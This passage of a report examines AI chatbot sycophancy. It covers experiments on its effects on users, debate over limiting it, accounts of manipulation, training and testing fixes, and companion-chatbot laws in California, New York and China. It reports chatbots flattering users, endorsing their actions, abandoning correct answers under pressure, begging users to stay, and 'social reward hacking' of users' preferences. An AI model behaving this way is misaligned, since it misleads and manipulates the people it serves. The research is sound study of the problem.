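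Most of the original participants did not take part in the follow-up, often because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had been less intensive users and had started with lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, but the follow-up may still lack the most devoted users.

### Whether small effects add up or fade

The effects in these experiments are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations after two or three weeks. How much they matter depends on what happens over years.

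The evidence is mixed on whether these effects grow over time. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-time change than a steady increase. People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. But in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood over time.

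In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the difference in time spent socialising grew by 0.024 standard deviations a day. At that rate it would reach almost nine standard deviations in a year, which is impossible, so the growth must level off at some point.

People who had used ChatGPT for longer became less lonely than newer users when they gave it up. This might mean that displacement builds up over the years. But early adopters may differ from other people in many ways, and the effect didn't depend on how many minutes a day people spent on AI.

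Small effects would grow if they fed on themselves. Suppose that someone confides in friends a little less because of a chatbot, that the friends drift away slightly, and that the person then relies on the chatbot more. If each unit of lost confiding leads to a further loss of $r$ units, the total loss is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With $r$ at 0.2, the final loss is 1.25 times the initial one. With $r$ at 0.8, it is five times as large, and if $r$ reached 1, the loss would keep growing until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured $r$, and it is unclear whether the loop exists. In the year-long survey in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness when loneliness was measured with a single question, but it did not predict the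 broader measure of social connection.

Displacement could also spread from users to the people around them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone talks to a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses a conversation too. The experiments on individual users don't measure this effect on their friends. Researchers could detect it by randomly assigning whole offices or student halls to go without AI and recording who talks to whom.

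The effects could fade if people stop comparing friends with chatbots once instant understanding no longer impresses them, or if they lose interest in chatbots, as 108 of the 439 Character.AI users did within about a year. But intensive users were more likely to continue and tended to use chatbots more for companionship later. The average effect could therefore shrink while the effect on a smaller group of committed users grows.

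## Whether approval that users prefer should be limited, and how

The measured effects of agreeable chatbots are mostly small, and many people like the chatbots that cause them. Anyone who wants limits therefore has to explain why users' own preferences shouldn't settle the matter. The usual argument has four premises:

- Chatbots approve of people more than other people do.
- Users prefer chatbots that do this.
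- The approval changes users in ways they would not endorse on reflection.
- Competition between companies will not correct the problem.

### Whether chatbots approve too much

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. But the human rate may be the wrong standard, because many users get too little support from the people around them.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* gives some support to the case against limiting approval that users prefer. It covers six months of posts and comments by 54,014 people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community. Positive feelings about ChatGPT's agreeableness appeared in about 10% of the discussions and serious concerns in about 9%, though these are rough estimates based on word lists. Some of the people who valued the approval were recovering from trauma, had low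 self-esteem or had few people to turn to. One user compared it to "unconditional positive regard", which the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy.

Rogers meant that a therapist should accept the client as a person, and a therapist can do that while questioning the client's plan to stop speaking to a sister. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot's verdict affected people's moral judgement, but a friendly tone had no detectable effect. So the objection is a good reason not to limit warmth or attention, but a weaker reason to let chatbots endorse whatever users do.

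### Whether users prefer it

In the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of people chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether this preference extends to everyday tasks. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They gave one no special instructions and told another, the "objective" version, to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. They told the other two to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly.

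The researchers first ran the four versions through standard tests. In one, a simulated user kept pressing the chatbot to accept a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions:

| | Objective | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
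| Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions after which people held a stronger opinion | 19% | 28% | 28% | 26% |
| Discussions after which people were less confident | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

On 5-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, and they didn't lengthen the conversations. People seem to dislike being challenged more than they enjoy extra flattery, at least from a chatbot that is already agreeable.

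Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in discussions that had no correct answer. Participants therefore had little chance to appreciate the objective version's accuracy, and the results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so a warmer chatbot that disagreed just as often might have got better ratings.

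If users do prefer approval, one objection to limiting it is that adults are entitled to choose flattery. No one proposes banning flattering portraits or calls to a friend who always takes your side. The objection is strong when people know what they are choosing, as when a SocialAI user asks for an audience of fans. It is weaker for ordinary chatbots, because people who think they are getting an impartial opinion haven't chosen flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

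### Whether users would reject the effects on reflection

Few people would want a chatbot to make them less willing to apologise when they were in the wrong, but the experiments measured only how people changed, not what they thought of the change afterwards. A few comments in the Reddit discussions do reflect on such effects. One user became confident in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then felt foolish and gave the project up after learning that the praise was indiscriminate. Another defended a stranger who had found ChatGPT's support helpful during a divorce, even though it never challenged her. Researchers could test whether people would object to the change by telling participants how their chatbot had been instructed, then asking whether they wanted to revise their opinion or apologise after all.

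The effects may also be too small to justify interference. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using a chatbot's feedback. Those who used the objective version added the most words, about 15 on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between the four versions.

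These studies had about 50 people per version, so they could have missed modest effects. The emails improved by an average of 0.30 points on a quality scale from 0 to 5. The confidence interval for the difference between the objective and ordinary versions ran from −0.13 to 0.18, so an advantage of more than half the average improvement is possible.

Small average effects can also matter at the extremes. Suppose satisfaction with social life follows a bell curve and 5% of people are dissatisfied enough to need help. If a chatbot lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the share would rise to 7.4%, adding 24,000 people per million users. This calculation assumes the effect lasts and is the same for everyone, which nobody has shown. Effects of this size give companies good reason to run cheap tests but don't justify stopping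 adults from using a chatbot they like.

### Whether competition will correct it

If users reward agreement, a company that makes its chatbot more candid risks losing them to a rival. But some users notice sycophancy and act on it. Reddit users described proposing deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be somebody else, and putting the same question to Claude or Gemini. Some rewrote their instructions to ChatGPT or skipped its compliments. Others switched chatbots or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

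These users are probably not typical. The researchers found the discussions by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, so the sample leaves out most people who never noticed it. Skipping compliments also removes only the most obvious part of sycophancy. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts seemed to change people's political attitudes more than validation did, and users can't skip one-sided facts unless they know what the chatbot left out.

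Competition may still do some good. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions gained nothing over the ordinary one, so companies may have little reason to keep adding flattery. Competition is more likely to reduce gushing praise, which annoys people, than a quiet bias towards the user's side, which many mistake for fairness.

### When approval becomes manipulative

A compliment can influence someone without manipulating them. Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires, and three well-known accounts give different answers for chatbots.

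*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as a hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This definition covers a chatbot whose users mistake its habitual agreement for impartial judgment. It applies less clearly to a companion character that begs a user not to leave, because the plea is not hidden.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) explains the plea better. Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be. A guilt trip is manipulative because it is meant to produce more guilt than the situation warrants. But this account requires someone who intends to manipulate, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended GPT-4o to flatter people in April 2025.

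Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, argues that manipulators are careless because they want to influence someone and don't care whether their method reveals good reasons to that person. This account fits engagement tuning best. Rewarding thumbs-up ratings favours any response that earns one, whether or not the user has a reason to feel pleased, and the company that chose the reward is responsible for that carelessness. However, the account also covers a lot of advertising and small talk, so being manipulative in this sense is not enough to justify a ban.

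In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) consider longer relationships with AI. Alignment usually means making an AI system act on people's goals and values. "Socioaffective" alignment also takes into account that the relationship with the AI can change those goals and values. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that bring longer conversations or better ratings but harm the user's long-term well-being. They judge well-being partly by three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with others.

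What users prefer "on reflection" is harder to judge when an AI companion may have influenced the reflection. Suppose a shy person talks to a companion every evening for a year and then says, sincerely, that they no longer want friends. The companion may have produced both the change and their endorsement of it. It would help to ask what they wanted before they started, and to ask again after a few weeks without the companion.

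For a single reply, a simpler test is whether the chatbot would have given the same approval if the user had behaved badly. "You handled that well" is presented as a judgement, so it misleads the user if the chatbot would have said it regardless. "I'm happy to talk this through" doesn't claim to judge anything, so it can be merely pleasant even if the chatbot says it to every user. Pleas to stay are a separate problem because they pressure users who have already decided to leave.

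### Changing the training and the tests

Companies can reduce sycophancy by changing what they reward. If a company subtracts an amount $c$ from the reward for agreeing, the formula from Shapira and colleagues for the rate of agreement, $p$, becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{(g-c)/w}$$

In the earlier example, the reward gap $g$ was 0.2, the penalty weight $w$ was 0.1 and the original model agreed with a false belief half the time. Setting the deduction $c$ to 0.2 keeps the rate of agreement at 50%. With $c$ at 0.1 the rate rises to 73%, and with $c$ at 0.3 it falls to 27%. A low rate is good when the user is wrong, but the same deduction would also make the chatbot contradict users who are right. The company therefore needs to know which users are right, which is feasible for questions about capital cities but much harder for family quarrels.

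Papadatos and Freedman partly solved this problem by training a detector for sycophancy on a reward model's internal activity and subtracting the detector's output from the reward. This made the chosen replies less sycophantic, but the accuracy of such a detector is limited by the examples of sycophancy it learns from.

Among commercial models, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in some ways but not in others. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, a newer but smaller model, cleared both sides in 25% of the conflicts in *ELEPHANT*, about the same rate as GPT-5.

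Release tests need several measures. When users said they really liked a piece of work, Naveed and Fain's ordinary version gave more positive feedback in 95% of the comparisons that had a clear result, slightly more often than the strongly sycophantic version (90%). Yet the ordinary version was far better at keeping to correct answers under pressure. A company that measured only one of these behaviours would misjudge its model. Tests should also include long conversations, the public website as well as the API, and small groups of vulnerable users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed the harm to such a group.

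Companies could also wait longer before asking users what they think. After its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues offers evidence that this would help, because its friendly chatbots lost more than half of their lead in engagement over four weeks. Return visits are a poor measure of satisfaction, since people can like a chatbot less and still find it harder to stop using it.

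A better test would randomly give some users a more candid version for three months, then ask everyone in the test whether they regretted acting on the AI's advice and how their relationships were going. A company would need about $16/d^2$ people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations. For an effect of 0.1, that is 1,600 people per group, which is a lot for a university but very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

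### Settings, labels and breaks

Users can already ask for more criticism. Naveed and Fain's objective version differed from the ordinary one only in its written instructions, which raised its accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points. On general-knowledge questions without pressure, all four versions got 53% to 54% right, so the instructions didn't make the model less knowledgeable. But they didn't remove sycophancy, as the objective version still cleared both sides in 19% of conflicts.

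Neutral questions may also help. One Reddit user recommended that someone who feels ill ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether bananas are an allergen. This wording avoids hinting at the desired answer but leaves out the symptom, which a doctor would want to know. Other users felt that customising ChatGPT made its answers less intelligent.

The main weakness of settings is that people have to want criticism before they turn it on, and those who trust a flattering chatbot most have the least reason to. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* suggests that chatbots should ask new users about their preferences during the first few weeks, when users have some experience to judge from. This would reach more people than a settings menu, but many might still choose the agreeable option, and the chatbot's default behaviour will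 probably matter more than any setting.

Labels that disclose an AI source deal with a different problem. They would protect users of a dating app that passes bots off as people, but they wouldn't show how often an AI sides with everyone. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew that a reply came from an AI were not significantly less influenced by its approval.

Breaks have some experimental support, since people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and socialised more. A pop-up that suggests a break is a much weaker intervention than two weeks without AI. The heaviest user in the 28-day ChatGPT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so a pop-up after three hours of continuous use would rarely if ever have appeared in that trial. It could reach people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion, but they may be the least willing to take the suggestion.

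Rules against delaying a user's exit are better targeted. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that such delays keep users in the conversation longer, and banning them takes nothing from people who want to keep talking.

### What the law covers in December 2026

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.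 It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), describes the bill's aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but none of the bill's duties limits flattery, declarations of love or pleas to stay. SB 243 does not prohibit a companion chatbot from begging an adult not to leave if the adult knows it is artificial.

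New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, is similar but requires regular notices for all users. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires them to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. Neither provision limits approval or dependence.

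A separate New York State Senate bill, *S. 9051--B* (2026), would limit approval directly by banning chatbots from "flattery or sycophancy" with minors from January 2027. The bill, which had reached its third reading in the Senate, would also ban emotional appeals, unprompted questions about a minor's feelings, and the use of personal information that the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier. Each violation could cost up to $25,000. The bill defines neither flattery nor sycophancy, so a court might have to decide whether praising a 14-year-old's first poem counts as either.

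China has gone furthest of the three. Its rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026 and apply to products that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools that don't. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, includes these rules:

- Companies may not make replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
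- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. Everyone gets a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it.
- Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to provide other human-like services to children under 14.

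The rules also ban excessive catering to users, but translations differ on what counts. In City-Yuwa's version, the ban covers catering that both induces dependence or addiction and damages the user's real relationships. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists catering, inducing dependence and undermining relationships as separate violations. If regulators have to prove damage to relationships, the ban will be hard to enforce, because even large experiments find only small effects. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines reach 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. Large companies could easily pay this, but regulators can also order a service to stop.

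*价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), by Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, compares the American laws with a draft of China's rules. In Xin's view, the American approach leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and gives weight to their other relationships. The comparison fits the laws in force, though New York's flattery bill would be an exception.

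| | AI disclosure | Self-harm | Special rules for minors | Approval or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If users could be misled, and always for known minors | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York, companion law | All users | Yes | No | No |
| China, human-like AI rules | All users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York, S. 9051-B (bill) | Bans posing as human to minors | Yes | Yes | Yes, for minors |

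The US House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out a duty of care, a general obligation to protect users from harm, which senators consider essential. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals that cover addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. John Curtis, the sponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act, a Senate bill introduced in June, said in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) that parents need to know AI isn't encouraging "unhealthy emotional dependence". None of these proposals can bind companies until both chambers pass the same text.

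The federal government may challenge the states' laws. An executive order from December 2025 set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funding from states with onerous ones, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies have pushed for wording in these laws that would exempt some of their main products. Such exemptions would matter because far more people get approval from general chatbots than from companion apps.

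Critics of the new laws worry about the burden on families and adult users. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that another federal bill would override parents' own choices. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards to bans and age checks. The age check in New York's flattery bill would require adults to prove their age before a chatbot could flatter them. A company could offer the banned features only after establishing that a user isn't a minor, and it couldn't just take the user's word.
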